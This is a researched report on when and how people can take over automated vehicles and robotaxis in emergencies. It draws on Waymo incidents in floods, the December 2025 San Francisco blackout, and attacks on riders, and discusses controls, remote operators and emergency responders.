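# Human takeover of automated vehicles in emergencies

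## Who can take control of an automated vehicle

A passenger in a driverless taxi sees that the road ahead is flooded, but the car's software has not recognised this and the car keeps going. The passenger has a few seconds to stop the car and may have no control within reach that can do so.

Human takeover of an automated vehicle means that a person stops, redirects or replaces the software driving it. Carmakers and researchers have mostly treated it as a routine event on motorways, in which the car reaches the limit of what it can handle, a signal sounds, and the driver takes the wheel. Floods, wildfires, riots and armed attacks fit this pattern badly because the developers may never have prepared the software to detect the danger, and the person who notices it may be a passenger without a licence, an employee watching a screen in another city or a firefighter standing in the road.

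### Levels and operating limits

In 2014, SAE International, an engineering standards body, published the scale commonly used to classify driving automation. It runs from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the vehicle could drive itself anywhere. The scale sorts vehicles by what a person still has to do, so it is a useful starting point for determining who can take over.

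At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. According to BMWBlog's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026), drivers using BMW's Highway Assistant, a typical Level 2 product, can keep their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h and confirm a lane change by glancing at the mirror, but they remain the legal driver and must watch the traffic at all times.

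At Level 3, the driver may look away from the road. The hardware and software of the car's automated driving system do the whole driving task while active, including watching the road. Someone crawling through a motorway jam can answer messages, but has to take the wheel when the system signals. People's Daily Online's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving* describes a Chinese pilot programme in which drivers may not close their eyes for long, leave their seat or unfasten their belt. Liability also changes, and S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) gives the manufacturer's liability at Level 3 and above as a main reason why carmakers hesitate to sell such systems.

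A Level 4 vehicle needs no human backup within set limits. A common example is the robotaxi, which carries paying passengers with no driver on board. Those passengers have no duty to stay awake.

Level 3 cars also have operating limits, which are the roads, weather and speeds for which the makers designed the system (its "operational design domain"). These limits can be very narrow. In the United States, Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, worked only on particular stretches of highway in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph (64 km/h), as Jacobs wrote in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*.

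The most visible limit on a robotaxi is the boundary of its service area. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, enlarged its Los Angeles service area of about 210 square miles in November 2026, but riders still could not travel to the city's main airport, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Waymo was still negotiating with airport officials. Such a boundary may therefore exist because the company lacks permission, even though the software might be able to handle the road beyond it, and that difference could be important in an evacuation.

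### Takeover requests, time budgets and stops

When a Level 3 system can no longer continue, it gives a takeover request, a signal that the driver must resume driving. Several laws call this a transition demand. BMW's Level 3 product, Personal Pilot L3, worked only up to 60 km/h, so the driver had to take over again when traffic sped up after a jam.

The time budget is the number of seconds between the takeover request, or the critical event, and the collision or system limit. For a fixed obstacle and a steady speed, it is distance divided by speed. A car at 60 km/h covers about 17 metres a second, so if a lorry is standing 100 metres ahead, the time budget is six seconds. At 130 km/h it is less than three. Researchers measure the driver's takeover time up to the first braking, steering or button press. It must be short enough to leave time within the budget for the manoeuvre itself.

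If nobody responds to a takeover request, for example because the driver has fallen asleep in a traffic jam, the system makes a minimal-risk stop. A robotaxi makes the same kind of stop without first asking anyone inside to take over. Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3* gives this ability as one reason Level 3 is expensive, because steering, brakes and power supply need backups that still work after a fault. China will regulate the manoeuvre in a mandatory standard from July 2027. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* mentions requirements for what triggers a minimum-risk strategy and how the vehicle carries it out.

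Such a stop is based on the assumption that a stationary car is safer than one that keeps driving in a situation it cannot handle. That assumption is fair in ordinary traffic but may be wrong on a road that a wildfire is about to cross.

### When the person acts first

An override is an action by a person that replaces or cancels what the system is doing, without a signal calling for it. For example, a driver might see a ball roll out between parked cars and brake before the car reacts. In a takeover request, by contrast, the system detects the problem and signals the driver.

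Takeover requests suit problems that a car can measure. Changan, a Chinese carmaker, built its Level 3 model with a backup that slows and stops the car if the main controller or the steering fails, according to AFPBB News' *中国の自動運転技術の商業化応用に向けた決定的な一歩*. The head of the Level 3 pilot at BAIC, another Chinese carmaker, said the conditions for using its system include normal network and satellite signals. An earthquake that knocked out the mobile network could therefore trigger a takeover request, because the car detects the loss of signal directly.

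In many emergencies, the software has no such measurement. Deep water can resemble wet asphalt, and a program that detects pedestrians may classify a man with a rifle as an ordinary pedestrian. Some Waymo cars have driven into flooded roads during extreme weather, and one headed towards fireworks in San Francisco on the Fourth of July in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Waymo to roll out driverless vehicles in 4 new US cities*. According to KEDT's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026), floodwater washed a Waymo vehicle off a road in San Antonio, and the company recalled vehicles in May and said by October that it had fixed the issues. In such cases, the software may have missed the hazard, or detected it and misjudged it. The difference matters little to someone inside the car, because either way the car drives on and no alarm sounds.

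In an emergency, overrides matter more than takeover requests, but they are also harder to carry out. With a takeover request, the car warns the driver that time is short. Without one, the person has only a few seconds after the hazard appears to notice it, conclude that the car will not react, find a control and use it. A sensible passenger will spend some of that time waiting to see whether the car brakes. The person can also be mistaken, for example if water ahead is only two centimetres deep or the car has stopped for a child whom the passenger cannot see.

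Some makers use a second computer instead of a human supervisor. Tingting Yuan, who runs the robotaxi business of the Chinese carmaker XPENG, says an independent fallback system monitors the primary driving system and intervenes when needed (Lucia, 2026, *China's robotaxi push puts its business models to a new test*). That should help when the primary system breaks down, but less so if the developers of both systems failed to foresee the hazard.

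### What people may need the vehicle to do

An occupant, meaning anyone inside the vehicle whether or not able or licensed to drive, may want four things from it in an emergency.

The simplest way for an occupant to take control is to stop the car, for example before it reaches water, smoke or a crowd. This requires only one button and no driving skill, but stopping in a fast lane creates another danger.

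The occupant may instead want a stationary car to move. The Hindustan Times reported that several Waymo cars stood in San Francisco's Fourth of July traffic until their batteries ran out. This was a nuisance, but it would have trapped any occupants if a fire or an armed attacker had been coming up the street. A button alone cannot solve this problem, because a person or a system must still choose a path and steer past whatever made the car stop.

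Sometimes the only way out is a route the system would not take, such as over a kerb, the wrong way along an empty carriageway, or down a road outside the service area. This is the most demanding of the four wishes because it takes the vehicle beyond its operating limits, where the makers have the least evidence that their software can cope. It therefore requires either a person who can steer or a system permitted to leave its usual roads.

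Finally, the occupant may want to get out. The car has to be stationary, the doors have to open, and it has to be safer outside than inside. Leaving is clearly safer when water is rising around the car, but in a hostile crowd the occupant may want the doors to stay locked.

During a single emergency, a passenger can want several of these things within minutes. In a flood, for example, they might want the car to stop before it reaches the water, then want it to reverse as the water rises, and then want to get out if the car does not move.

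In a fifth case, a police officer or firefighter outside the vehicle needs to move a car that is blocking a fire engine or an evacuation route, perhaps with nobody inside. The officer has legal authority over traffic but may never have seen the model. Any control that an unfamiliar officer can use easily is also easy for a thief to use, which is one reason to arrange access in advance. KEDT reported that Texas adopted rules in 2026 that require operators of automated vehicles to draw up emergency plans with local law enforcement.

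### Who can reach which controls

Four kinds of people might carry out these actions: a licensed driver at the wheel, a passenger, a remote operator and an emergency responder.

The driver of a Level 3 car is best placed to take control. The steering wheel and pedals are within reach, and a driver who is awake and understands the situation can attempt all four actions.

Almost anyone can be a robotaxi passenger, including people who cannot drive. Waymo accepts riders aged 13 to 17 on teen accounts, and each account holder may bring up to three companions of the same age; the accounts will cover eight US cities after an expansion in December 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Everyone in the car may therefore be too young to drive. Some riders will be blind. Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, has braille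 on its emergency-brake and door-opening buttons, according to Huxiu's *特斯拉，是Robotaxi的救星吗？* (2026).

Remote operators work for the company that runs the fleet. They can advise the system while it continues to drive, which is called remote assistance, or steer and brake the vehicle themselves, which is called remote driving. Both require a working data link and an available operator. Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, has gone from 20 vehicles per remote safety operator to 30, according to Huxiu. Such a ratio makes sense when few cars need help at once, but a flood or power failure could leave dozens waiting in the same few minutes.

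The controls each person can reach also depend on the vehicle. Kothari reported in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* that Tesla uses the Cybercab in Austin and Dallas and the Model Y, an ordinary car with a steering wheel, in its other robotaxi cities. Like the Cybercab, the robotaxi from Amazon's subsidiary Zoox has no human controls, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken*. The table below shows what is physically possible; a company's rules or software may allow less.

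| Person | Level 3 car | Robotaxi with a steering wheel | Robotaxi without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed driver at the wheel | Wheel, pedals and doors | No driver on board | No driving seat |
| Passenger | Doors; the wheel only by reaching across the driver | Doors and any stop button; wheel and pedals from the front seats, if they respond | Buttons; in the Cybercab, for emergency braking and opening the doors |
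| Remote operator | Usually none, since the driver is the backup | Advice to the system, or steering and braking if the company uses remote driving | The same; in the Cybercab also the doors |
| Emergency responder | Wheel and pedals, once inside | Wheel and pedals, once inside and if they respond | No wheel to take; needs the operating company or a tow truck |

The Cybercab's two buttons let a passenger stop the car and get out. Only the system and the company control when it moves off and whether it leaves the permitted roads. Private owners may soon be in the same position, because Tesla has put the vehicle on sale for $29,990 and aims to make the first deliveries in December (Klender, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*). If the private version keeps the same layout, an owner's driving experience will give them no extra control in a flood.

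### Level 3 cars and robotaxi services in December 2026

Private buyers have few Level 3 cars to choose from, if any. BMW withdrew its system in mid-2026, and Mercedes-Benz sells the revised S-Class and EQS without Drive Pilot, as Auto.cz reported in *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. In China, Changan and BAIC hold the first conditional permits, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国工信部司长：自动驾驶即将进入商业化推广阶段* (2026), but in February consumers could not buy either company's model. The maker of the Voyah Taishan claims to sell a Level 3 car there, according to Rambler's *В Китае стартовали продажи Voyah Taishan с автопилотом L3*, but this is hard to reconcile with those permits. Robotaxi services are expanding. Waymo operates in 15 US cities and Tesla in eight in Texas and Florida, while Zoox has charged for rides in Las Vegas since August, as The Straits Times reported in *Amazon’s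 Zoox, Alphabet’s Waymo expand robotaxi services to more US cities*. Baidu's Apollo Go covers 30 cities, Lucia reported. Pony.ai and WeRide also run services in China, and XPENG carries only invited users.

BMW's development chief, Joachim Post, told reporters that too few customers wanted to pay for Level 3 and that he expects advanced Level 2 systems to become the norm in the mass market. If he is right, the people most likely to encounter a flood while software is steering will be Level 2 drivers, who should already be watching the road, and robotaxi passengers, who have no duty to watch it and few controls for taking over.

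## Incident reports: floods, storms, fires, earthquakes and power failures

Several floods and one large power failure have left robotaxi passengers in cars that did not do what the situation required. The best-documented cases involve Waymo. Most of these caused delays rather than injuries, but reporters and officials recorded what the car did, who was inside and who got it moving again. We can use these details to ask whether a control the passenger could operate would have made a difference.

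### San Antonio and the flood recall

On 20 April 2026 a storm dropped 4.42 inches (112 mm) of rain on San Antonio's airport. An empty Waymo entered a flooded road and the current pulled it away, according to KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026). The car ended up in Salado Creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026).

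In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US road safety agency NHTSA, Waymo reported that one of its cars detected potentially impassable water on a road with a 40 mph limit and continued at reduced speed. The defect, as Waymo described it, is that on higher-speed roads the car may slow but not stop when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to cross. Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank.

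The recall covered 3,791 driving systems, but no car had to be taken to a garage. Waymo owns the whole fleet, and on the day of the incident it restricted when and where the cars could drive. It used weather controls and altered maps to keep them off faster roads at times and places where flooding was likely. These changes narrowed the operating limits but did not settle what a car would do if it met deep water anyway. A final remedy was still under development on 11 May, when NHTSA asked Waymo, in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), for an amended report describing it.

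Nobody was aboard to override the car, but the same software also drove passengers. At 40 mph a car covers about 18 metres a second, and with moderate braking on a wet road (3 metres per second squared) it needs about 53 metres to stop. A passenger who first noticed the water from 100 metres away would therefore have had about two and a half seconds to find and press a stop button in time. Because the car slowed by itself, the passenger would have had slightly longer, but also a reason to wait, since the car would have seemed about to stop.

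### Why standing water is hard to judge

Sensors can detect water more easily than they can measure its depth. Many robotaxis use lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflection of laser pulses. At a shallow angle, calm water reflects much of the light away from the car, so the sensor may get no return or a return from something reflected in the surface. Wet asphalt can also cause missing returns. A camera picks up shine and reflections, which look much the same over two centimetres of water as over sixty. Radar waves also bounce off the surface, so they can't be used to measure the road underneath.

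The software therefore has to infer the depth. It can compare the waterline with a kerb or the wheels of a car ahead, or use a stored map of the road's height. If the map shows a dip of 80 centimetres under a bridge and the water reaches both edges of the dip, the middle is about 80 centimetres deep. However, the map is no help if the flood has washed the road away, and depth alone does not show how fast the water is moving. AccuWeather notes that water that looks shallow can hide stalled vehicles, missing pavement or a strong current, which endangers human drivers too.

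A developer could avoid the San Antonio outcome by making the car stop for any water it cannot measure, but in ordinary heavy rain the car would then stop at one puddle after another and block the traffic behind it. The developer has to set a threshold that balances the risk of driving into deep water against the risk of stopping unnecessarily, and Waymo's cars have since had both problems.

### Atlanta: flooded before the alert

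On 20 May 2026, a month after the recall measures took effect, Rachael Knudsen, a videographer at The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, took a Waymo through southwest Atlanta in a rainstorm. The newspaper reported that her usual 20-minute commute took two and a half hours because the car got stuck three times.

The first time, the car was trying to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church car park. A customer service agent had to reverse it manually. About 15 minutes later, it entered a flooded road near Morehouse College at normal speed, jerked, stopped for five to ten minutes and pulled out of the water by itself. The third time, it stopped in water under a bridge. Knudsen saw other cars passing more easily in the left lane, where the water was shallower, but the Waymo had taken the right lane. An agent reversed it again.

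The app estimated that roadside help would arrive in 54 minutes. After Knudsen spoke to customer service, an Uber with a human driver picked her up in about 20 minutes. Waymo said that her car eventually continued without a tow and that only one of its vehicles in Atlanta needed recovery that day.

A stop button might have kept her out of the water near Morehouse College, if she had noticed the water in time and nobody was following closely. It would have been less useful under the bridge, because the better choice there was to change lanes, and a passenger cannot request that with a single stop button. Once the car was stuck, she needed it to reverse, and twice that required an agent. The church car park is the most awkward of the three cases for designers of minimal-risk stops, because the car got into trouble while looking for a safe place to stop. A passenger looking through the windscreen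 could have seen that the place was under water, but would have had to interrupt a manoeuvre meant to protect them.

The recall measures did not prevent any of this. The defect Waymo had reported concerned higher-speed roads, not church car parks. The measures also depended on knowing where floods were likely, and Waymo told the newspaper that Atlanta flooded before a flash flood advisory had gone out.

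Forecasters issue an alert for an area based on radar, rain gauges and reports from the ground. An underpass with a blocked drain can fill within minutes, while that evidence is still coming in, so the first cars may reach it before the alert is issued. Some floods are not caused by weather, and Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to a burst water main.

Alerts work when they come early enough. On 25 December 2025 Waymo suspended service in the San Francisco Bay Area because of a flash flood warning issued early that morning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. In late May 2026 it paused service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities, partly because more rain was forecast. A pause keeps people from setting out, but passengers already on the road when the rain arrives still depend on how the car reacts to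 water.

### San Francisco: cars that stopped in the water

By October 2026 Waymo said it had fixed the flooding issues, KEDT reported. On 18 November a storm brought downtown San Francisco 58.7 mm of rain, the most for that date since 1918. Waymo had followed the forecast for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, but it did not suspend the service until after 11 a.m., according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). At least five Waymo cars got stuck in flooded streets, according to the mayor.

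A Waymo carrying Amy Gutiérrez stopped at the flooded junction of Fell Street and Masonic Avenue, and other drivers honked at it. After half an hour of failed attempts, company staff remotely moved it to the right-hand lane. Another Waymo stood in the middle of a road, and its passenger was told to stay inside, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

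In San Antonio, the car drove on when it should have stopped. Several of the San Francisco cars did nearly the reverse, stopping where a human driver might have continued through the shallower lane or at least cleared the junction. A stop button would have been useless to Gutiérrez, whose car had been standing still for half an hour. A way to tell it to creep forward to the kerb would have helped, as would a steering wheel that responded to her. She was in no immediate danger, so she lost only time, but half an hour would have been far too long if the water had been rising quickly. Getting out might then have been the better choice, even though she would have had to wade across a junction full of impatient drivers.

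Five days later, Waymo acted sooner. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that the company suspended its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before a forecast storm and after several days of discussion with the mayor's office. Waymo gave no date for resuming service. For now, keeping its cars away from floods is Waymo's most reliable way of dealing with them.

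### The power failure of December 2025

A power failure comes without warning. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly one-third of San Francisco and turned off the traffic lights there. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo said in its account of the day, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

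The trouble came from a safety check that cars made at some traffic lights that had lost power. Each car sent a remote employee a request to confirm that its plan was safe, and waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks when its fleet was small, and it said they had worked in smaller outages. This time, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed.

A backlog of this kind can grow quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that staff can answer 60 requests a minute and the cars send 90. After ten minutes, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one will take five minutes to reach the front of the queue. Each waiting car also blocks part of a junction, which worsens the traffic and makes the scene more confusing for the next car, so another request becomes more likely. In March 2026 Waymo said it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country, according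 to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Even with all of them on shift at once, there would have been only one operator for about every 43 cars.

The scale of the disruption is clearer than in any of the floods. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state commission that regulates robotaxi services, reports that Waymo's 829 cars in the affected area stalled for more than two minutes 1,593 times between noon and 11 p.m., an average of nearly twice per car. In 96% of these stoppages, the car eventually drove on. Waymo knew of 62 other cases in which its roadside crews or tow trucks had to collect a vehicle.

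The San Francisco blackout was mostly a nuisance for passengers. Waymo told Fortune (2025) that most trips under way were completed. *Waymos Just Gave Up When a Blackout Took Down San Francisco’s Traffic* (Ismail, 2025) relays the account of a rider whose car stopped at a crowded crossing about a minute from his destination. He waited several minutes, phoned customer support, then got out and walked, without needing to use any driving controls.

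An override might have helped the passenger if he had wanted to stay in the car. The software was waiting for a person to confirm that the junction was safe to cross, and he could see the junction from his seat. A button that let passengers give that confirmation would have removed some requests from the queue, though not those from empty cars. It would also have relied on someone with no training, and perhaps no driving licence, to judge whether it was safe to cross a junction full of pedestrians.

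The people who most needed to move the cars were emergency workers outside them. The city sent out an ambulance at 5:14 p.m., and a disabled Waymo stopped it on the way. Staff called the company's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo fully blocked a street near a working fire while a dispatcher waited on hold. At the substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo to make room for the units behind them. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

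The fire department's procedure for such cases has several steps. Firefighters first try to direct the car with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's exterior speaker and microphone. If the company's employee cannot move the car remotely, the company may release control to the firefighters, who then move it themselves. On an ordinary day this may take a few minutes. During the outage, the procedure could fail at the second step because the people who had to answer were already overloaded by the cars. A local control that worked without the company's permission would have helped the ambulance crew far more than it would have helped any passenger.

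Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called the company's chief executive to ask for the cars to leave the streets, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). The suspension did not clear the roads at once, and the transport agency received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m. It counted 42 incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Waymo has since given its cars more information about regional outages so that they cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. It also says it has improved staffing for large incidents, but its representative could not tell city supervisors how many people it had added.

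Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of automated vehicles, calls the outage a common-cause failure. Cars with the same software react alike, so an unforeseen event can defeat all of them at once, whereas human drivers react differently to a dark junction, and most keep the traffic moving when a few get it wrong. He told Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, that even 98% success is not much comfort with 1,000 cars on the road, because 20 of them would still be in trouble at the same moment. Baidu, like Waymo, has had this problem. At least a hundred of its robotaxis stopped abruptly in traffic in a Chinese city in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

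### Wildfire and the rule against driving into smoke

None of these incidents involved a wildfire, and power failures are a poor guide to what would happen in one, because a car stopped in a dark street is usually safe. Predictions about wildfires have to be based on how the cars and their operators behave.

Smoke scatters light, which shortens the range of cameras and lidar. A cautious developer will make the car slow down, turn back or stop when that range is too short. On an ordinary day this is right, since nobody should drive blindly into the smoke from a lorry burning on a motorway.

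In a wildfire, the only road out may run through smoke for a few hundred metres while the fire approaches from behind. A car that obeys the rule stops at the edge of the smoke, or turns round and heads back towards the flames. The occupant may learn that the road ahead is passable from an evacuation order, a firefighter waving traffic through or cars coming out of the smoke. Unless the software has been given that information, it will apply the same rule as it does to the burning lorry.

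Fleet-wide decisions could have the same effect. During the San Francisco outage, Waymo directed its cars to pull over and park to keep them out of the way of emergency vehicles, but reports of cars blocking the streets kept coming in for hours after the service stopped. The city's fire and emergency departments later asked Waymo to connect its software to their "avoid the area" messages so that its cars would not enter emergency zones, but the company's representative would not commit to this. Unless the operator makes an exception, an order to park or a ban on the surrounding streets could hold a car inside an emergency zone when it needs to carry a passenger out. Both measures make sense for cars that are empty or still outside the zone.

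As of December 2026, Waymo's robotaxis also cannot use freeways, even if a freeway is the quickest way out of a burning district. California's motor vehicle department barred them from the state's freeways on 17 November, after incidents involving emergency vehicles and construction sites, and the company then withdrew them from freeways everywhere else.

A stop button does not help a passenger who needs the car to continue into smoke or leave its permitted roads. Both actions are easy to get wrong. A passenger cannot see through smoke any better than a camera can, and the smoke may hide flames or an abandoned car. The argument for letting the passenger decide is strongest when they have information the system lacks, such as a firefighter's instruction.

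### Earthquakes, hurricanes, tornadoes and ice

The discussion of earthquakes is based on warnings rather than a documented case. The Star's *After power outage, San Francisco wonders* (2025) reports that city officials called for an investigation two days after the December outage, and that the failure raised fears that stalled robotaxis might impede an evacuation after a major earthquake. Koopman, quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), argued that regulators should now demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake.

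It is reasonable to extrapolate from a power failure to an earthquake, because an earthquake can also turn off traffic lights across a city. In its filing, San Francisco also mentions gas leaks that set buildings on fire and damage to the roads that emergency vehicles and evacuees would use, and recalls the fires that followed the 1906 earthquake. If the mobile network also failed, no number of remote staff could answer the cars' requests. Missy Cummings, who directs an autonomy and robotics centre at George Mason University, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. These would help if staff were short or a control room was lost, but a car with no data connection would need instructions from someone physically there.

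Koopman proposes a full-scale rehearsal for robotaxis in San Francisco, similar to the emergency exercise that US airports must stage every three years with volunteers playing the injured. Such a drill is meant to expose assumptions that nobody knew they had made, such as that a telephone number on a list is correct. A drill before December 2025 might well have shown that a hotline able to handle one blocked street could not handle dozens.

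Hurricanes and tornadoes differ mainly in how much warning they give. Waymo says it monitors forecasts, alerts and live weather and adjusts its operations, which has often meant pausing service. Before a hurricane, operators usually have days to bring the cars in. Doing so protects the fleet and its passengers but removes a means of escape for people who do not own a car. A tornado warning may come only minutes ahead, so some passengers would probably still be on the road. Those who wanted to reach a solid building would need the car to let them out somewhere other than the booked destination.

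Waymo began service in Denver in September 2026 but was still testing its vehicles in snow and winter conditions in late November, the Los Angeles Times reported. On ice, a passenger who overrides the software by ordering a sudden stop may cause the skid that the software was braking gently to avoid.

### What incident reports leave out

The number of incidents means little without the number of times that nothing went wrong. The data from the December outage come closest to including both, with 7,000 dark signals crossed and 1,593 stoppages, but these figures are not exactly comparable because a car could also stall away from a dark signal. For the floods, neither the recall documents nor the press reports say how many flooded streets Waymo's cars avoided or crossed safely. Without that number, nobody can calculate how often the software fails in high water, or whether human drivers, who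 also drive into floods, do worse.

Crash statistics leave out incidents without a collision. Waymo says its cars have 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in San Francisco. Even if that is correct, the figure does not include a car that stands in a flooded junction for half an hour without hitting anything.

The company also holds most of the data. In January 2026, California's regulators asked Waymo about the outage, but it did not give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo later published the totals but claimed confidentiality for the details, so the city could not find out where each car had stopped or for how long. In July the mayor asked the state to require companies to share live operational data with cities, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges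 state to tighten robotaxi regulations*.

Public records are also incomplete. The city documented first responders moving a Waymo at least four times during the outage, while the company knew of two. The transport agency believes its own count is too low because its staff were busy running buses and directing traffic, which left little time to write reports. Press figures can also be wrong. KQED reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stoppages, which is almost twice the number of cars.

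Many events leave no public record. Knudsen's ride is known in detail because she works for a newspaper. If a car carries a frightened passenger through 30 centimetres of water and comes out on the other side, the company's records may show only a completed trip. Nobody reports a ride on which the software is right and the passenger is wrong, for example when the car crosses a shallow puddle that looks deep from the back seat. Incident reports therefore consist mainly of cases in which the software did badly, and they make an override look more useful than it would be across all the rides on which a passenger might have used it.

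## Incident reports: attacks, crowds, police operations and closed roads

People, unlike floodwater, react to a robotaxi, and some in San Francisco and Los Angeles have kept one from moving by standing close to it while they threatened the passengers. Other robotaxis have driven into places that police officers or road workers had closed. Some riders wanted the car to move and others wanted it to stop, while the police and paramedics outside usually needed it out of the way, so a single control could rarely have served all of them.

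### Riders held in place by attackers

In 2024, two men stood in front of Amina Green's Waymo at a red light in San Francisco and asked for her phone number. Nobody touched her, but the car stayed where it was and she could not make it leave. It showed a message saying roughly that help would come shortly, according to 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic*.

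In January 2026, a man attacked a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two other passengers home through San Francisco. He crossed in front of the car, then turned back and began screaming at them. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. The passengers called 911 and Waymo's support line. Support told them it would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that they would be all right with the doors locked, according to The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), a New York Times report. After about six minutes, cheering bystanders distracted the man, and he moved far enough away for the car to leave. The police report supports Fulop's account.

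In May 2026, two vandals smashed the windscreen of a stationary Waymo while Sherman Watson sat in the front passenger seat. For about ten minutes, he could neither sound the horn nor get customer service to move the car (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*). The steering wheel was within arm's reach, but Waymo's software does not let a rider take over during an attack.

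Other riders have found the locked car reassuring. Five men on e-bikes surrounded Anders Sorman-Nilsson's Waymo in Los Angeles in May 2025, banged on the windows and told him to open up. They gave up after about five minutes. He told the newspaper he felt safe, partly because the car's cameras were recording the men and partly because a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. The recordings may be less useful to riders than he assumed, since Waymo refused to give Watson the footage of his own attack.

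### Why one person is enough

A robotaxi's software keeps a gap between the car and any person it detects. It predicts where nearby people might step and waits if every available path would bring the car too close to one of them. The software uses people's positions and movements rather than their motives, so the car waits for a man who is blocking it to threaten its passengers just as it would for a pedestrian who has stopped to read a message. With a kerb on one side and traffic on the other, one person in front of the car can keep it from moving forward, and a second person behind it can keep it from reversing.

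SFist (2026), a local news site that summarised Fulop's story, asks whether his car should have tried to escape even if it risked hitting the attacker or a pedestrian. The car may have been able to leave with less risk than that. The man moved between windows, so he was probably beside the car for some of the six minutes. At 5 km/h, a car moves its own length in about three and a half seconds, and a taxi driver might have pulled away while the man was at the side. The software kept the car stopped until he was further away. Allowing the car to move very slowly with a smaller gap would free it sooner, but would also bring its wheels closer to innocent people's feet.

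These riders had five to ten minutes, long enough to climb into the driver's seat, but no control there would have worked. A stop button would have been useless because the cars had already stopped, and opening the doors would have let the attackers in. Staying inside is good advice as long as the windows hold, but Fulop thought the man would eventually have broken through if he had kept hammering on one window.

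Some riders faced threats that a car could have escaped without driving towards anyone. In one of several riders' accounts that TechSpot relays from The Washington Post, a woman named as Stephanie was on her way home with her sister when a car full of young men followed their Waymo and catcalled. A 911 dispatcher told her they could not send police to a moving vehicle. If the car had stopped, the police could have come, but the men could have reached it first. Waymo says riders can use its app to change the destination or ask the car to pull over, so Stephanie might have been able to send the car to a police station, but she wanted a driver who could change the route at once to get away from the men.

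Another rider was waiting at a red light when a man tried to get into the car and briefly showed what looked like a knife. The car might have had to run the red light to get away. Koopman told the Post that there are limits to what developers can program a car to do, especially if the action might break traffic laws. A button that let the rider order the car to leave would solve only part of the problem, because the software would still have to find a gap in the crossing traffic.

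Waymo called the attack on Fulop's car a "rare occurrence" and said its support staff had stayed on the phone with the riders. Fulop stopped using Waymo for a time and said he would avoid it at night unless the company changed its policy. Green, who was also threatened, still felt safer in a Waymo than with ride-hailing drivers, some of whom had watched YouTube while driving.

### Crowds and riots

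A lone attacker may lose interest after a few minutes, but in a crowd someone else can take his place. Because the car has to keep its distance from people, it then has little chance of leaving, so a passenger needs to get out or turn back before the crowd surrounds it.

On 8 June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, people attacked at least five Waymos. They smashed windows, sprayed slogans on the doors and set cars on fire, according to SiliconANGLE's *After cars destroyed in protests, Waymo suspends operations* (2025). No riders were hurt, and a company spokesman told Fortune (2025) that they had got out before the vandalism began.

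Waymo told 404 Media (2025) that it had disabled its cars' ability to drive into downtown Los Angeles. According to Fortune, downtown service ended on Monday, the day after the fires. The company also withdrew from part of San Francisco. Like pausing service before a storm, such a restriction prevents new trips but does not help a passenger already surrounded by a crowd.

Vandals have also attacked cars with people inside. The Star reported on a 2024 video of three women screaming while a group sprayed paint on their robotaxi. In the same year, a San Francisco man tried to cover the sensors of a stationary car with passengers aboard. Covering the sensors can leave a car unable to move even after the attacker leaves, because the software no longer receives enough information to drive. A person could still drive the car by sight if it had a steering wheel.

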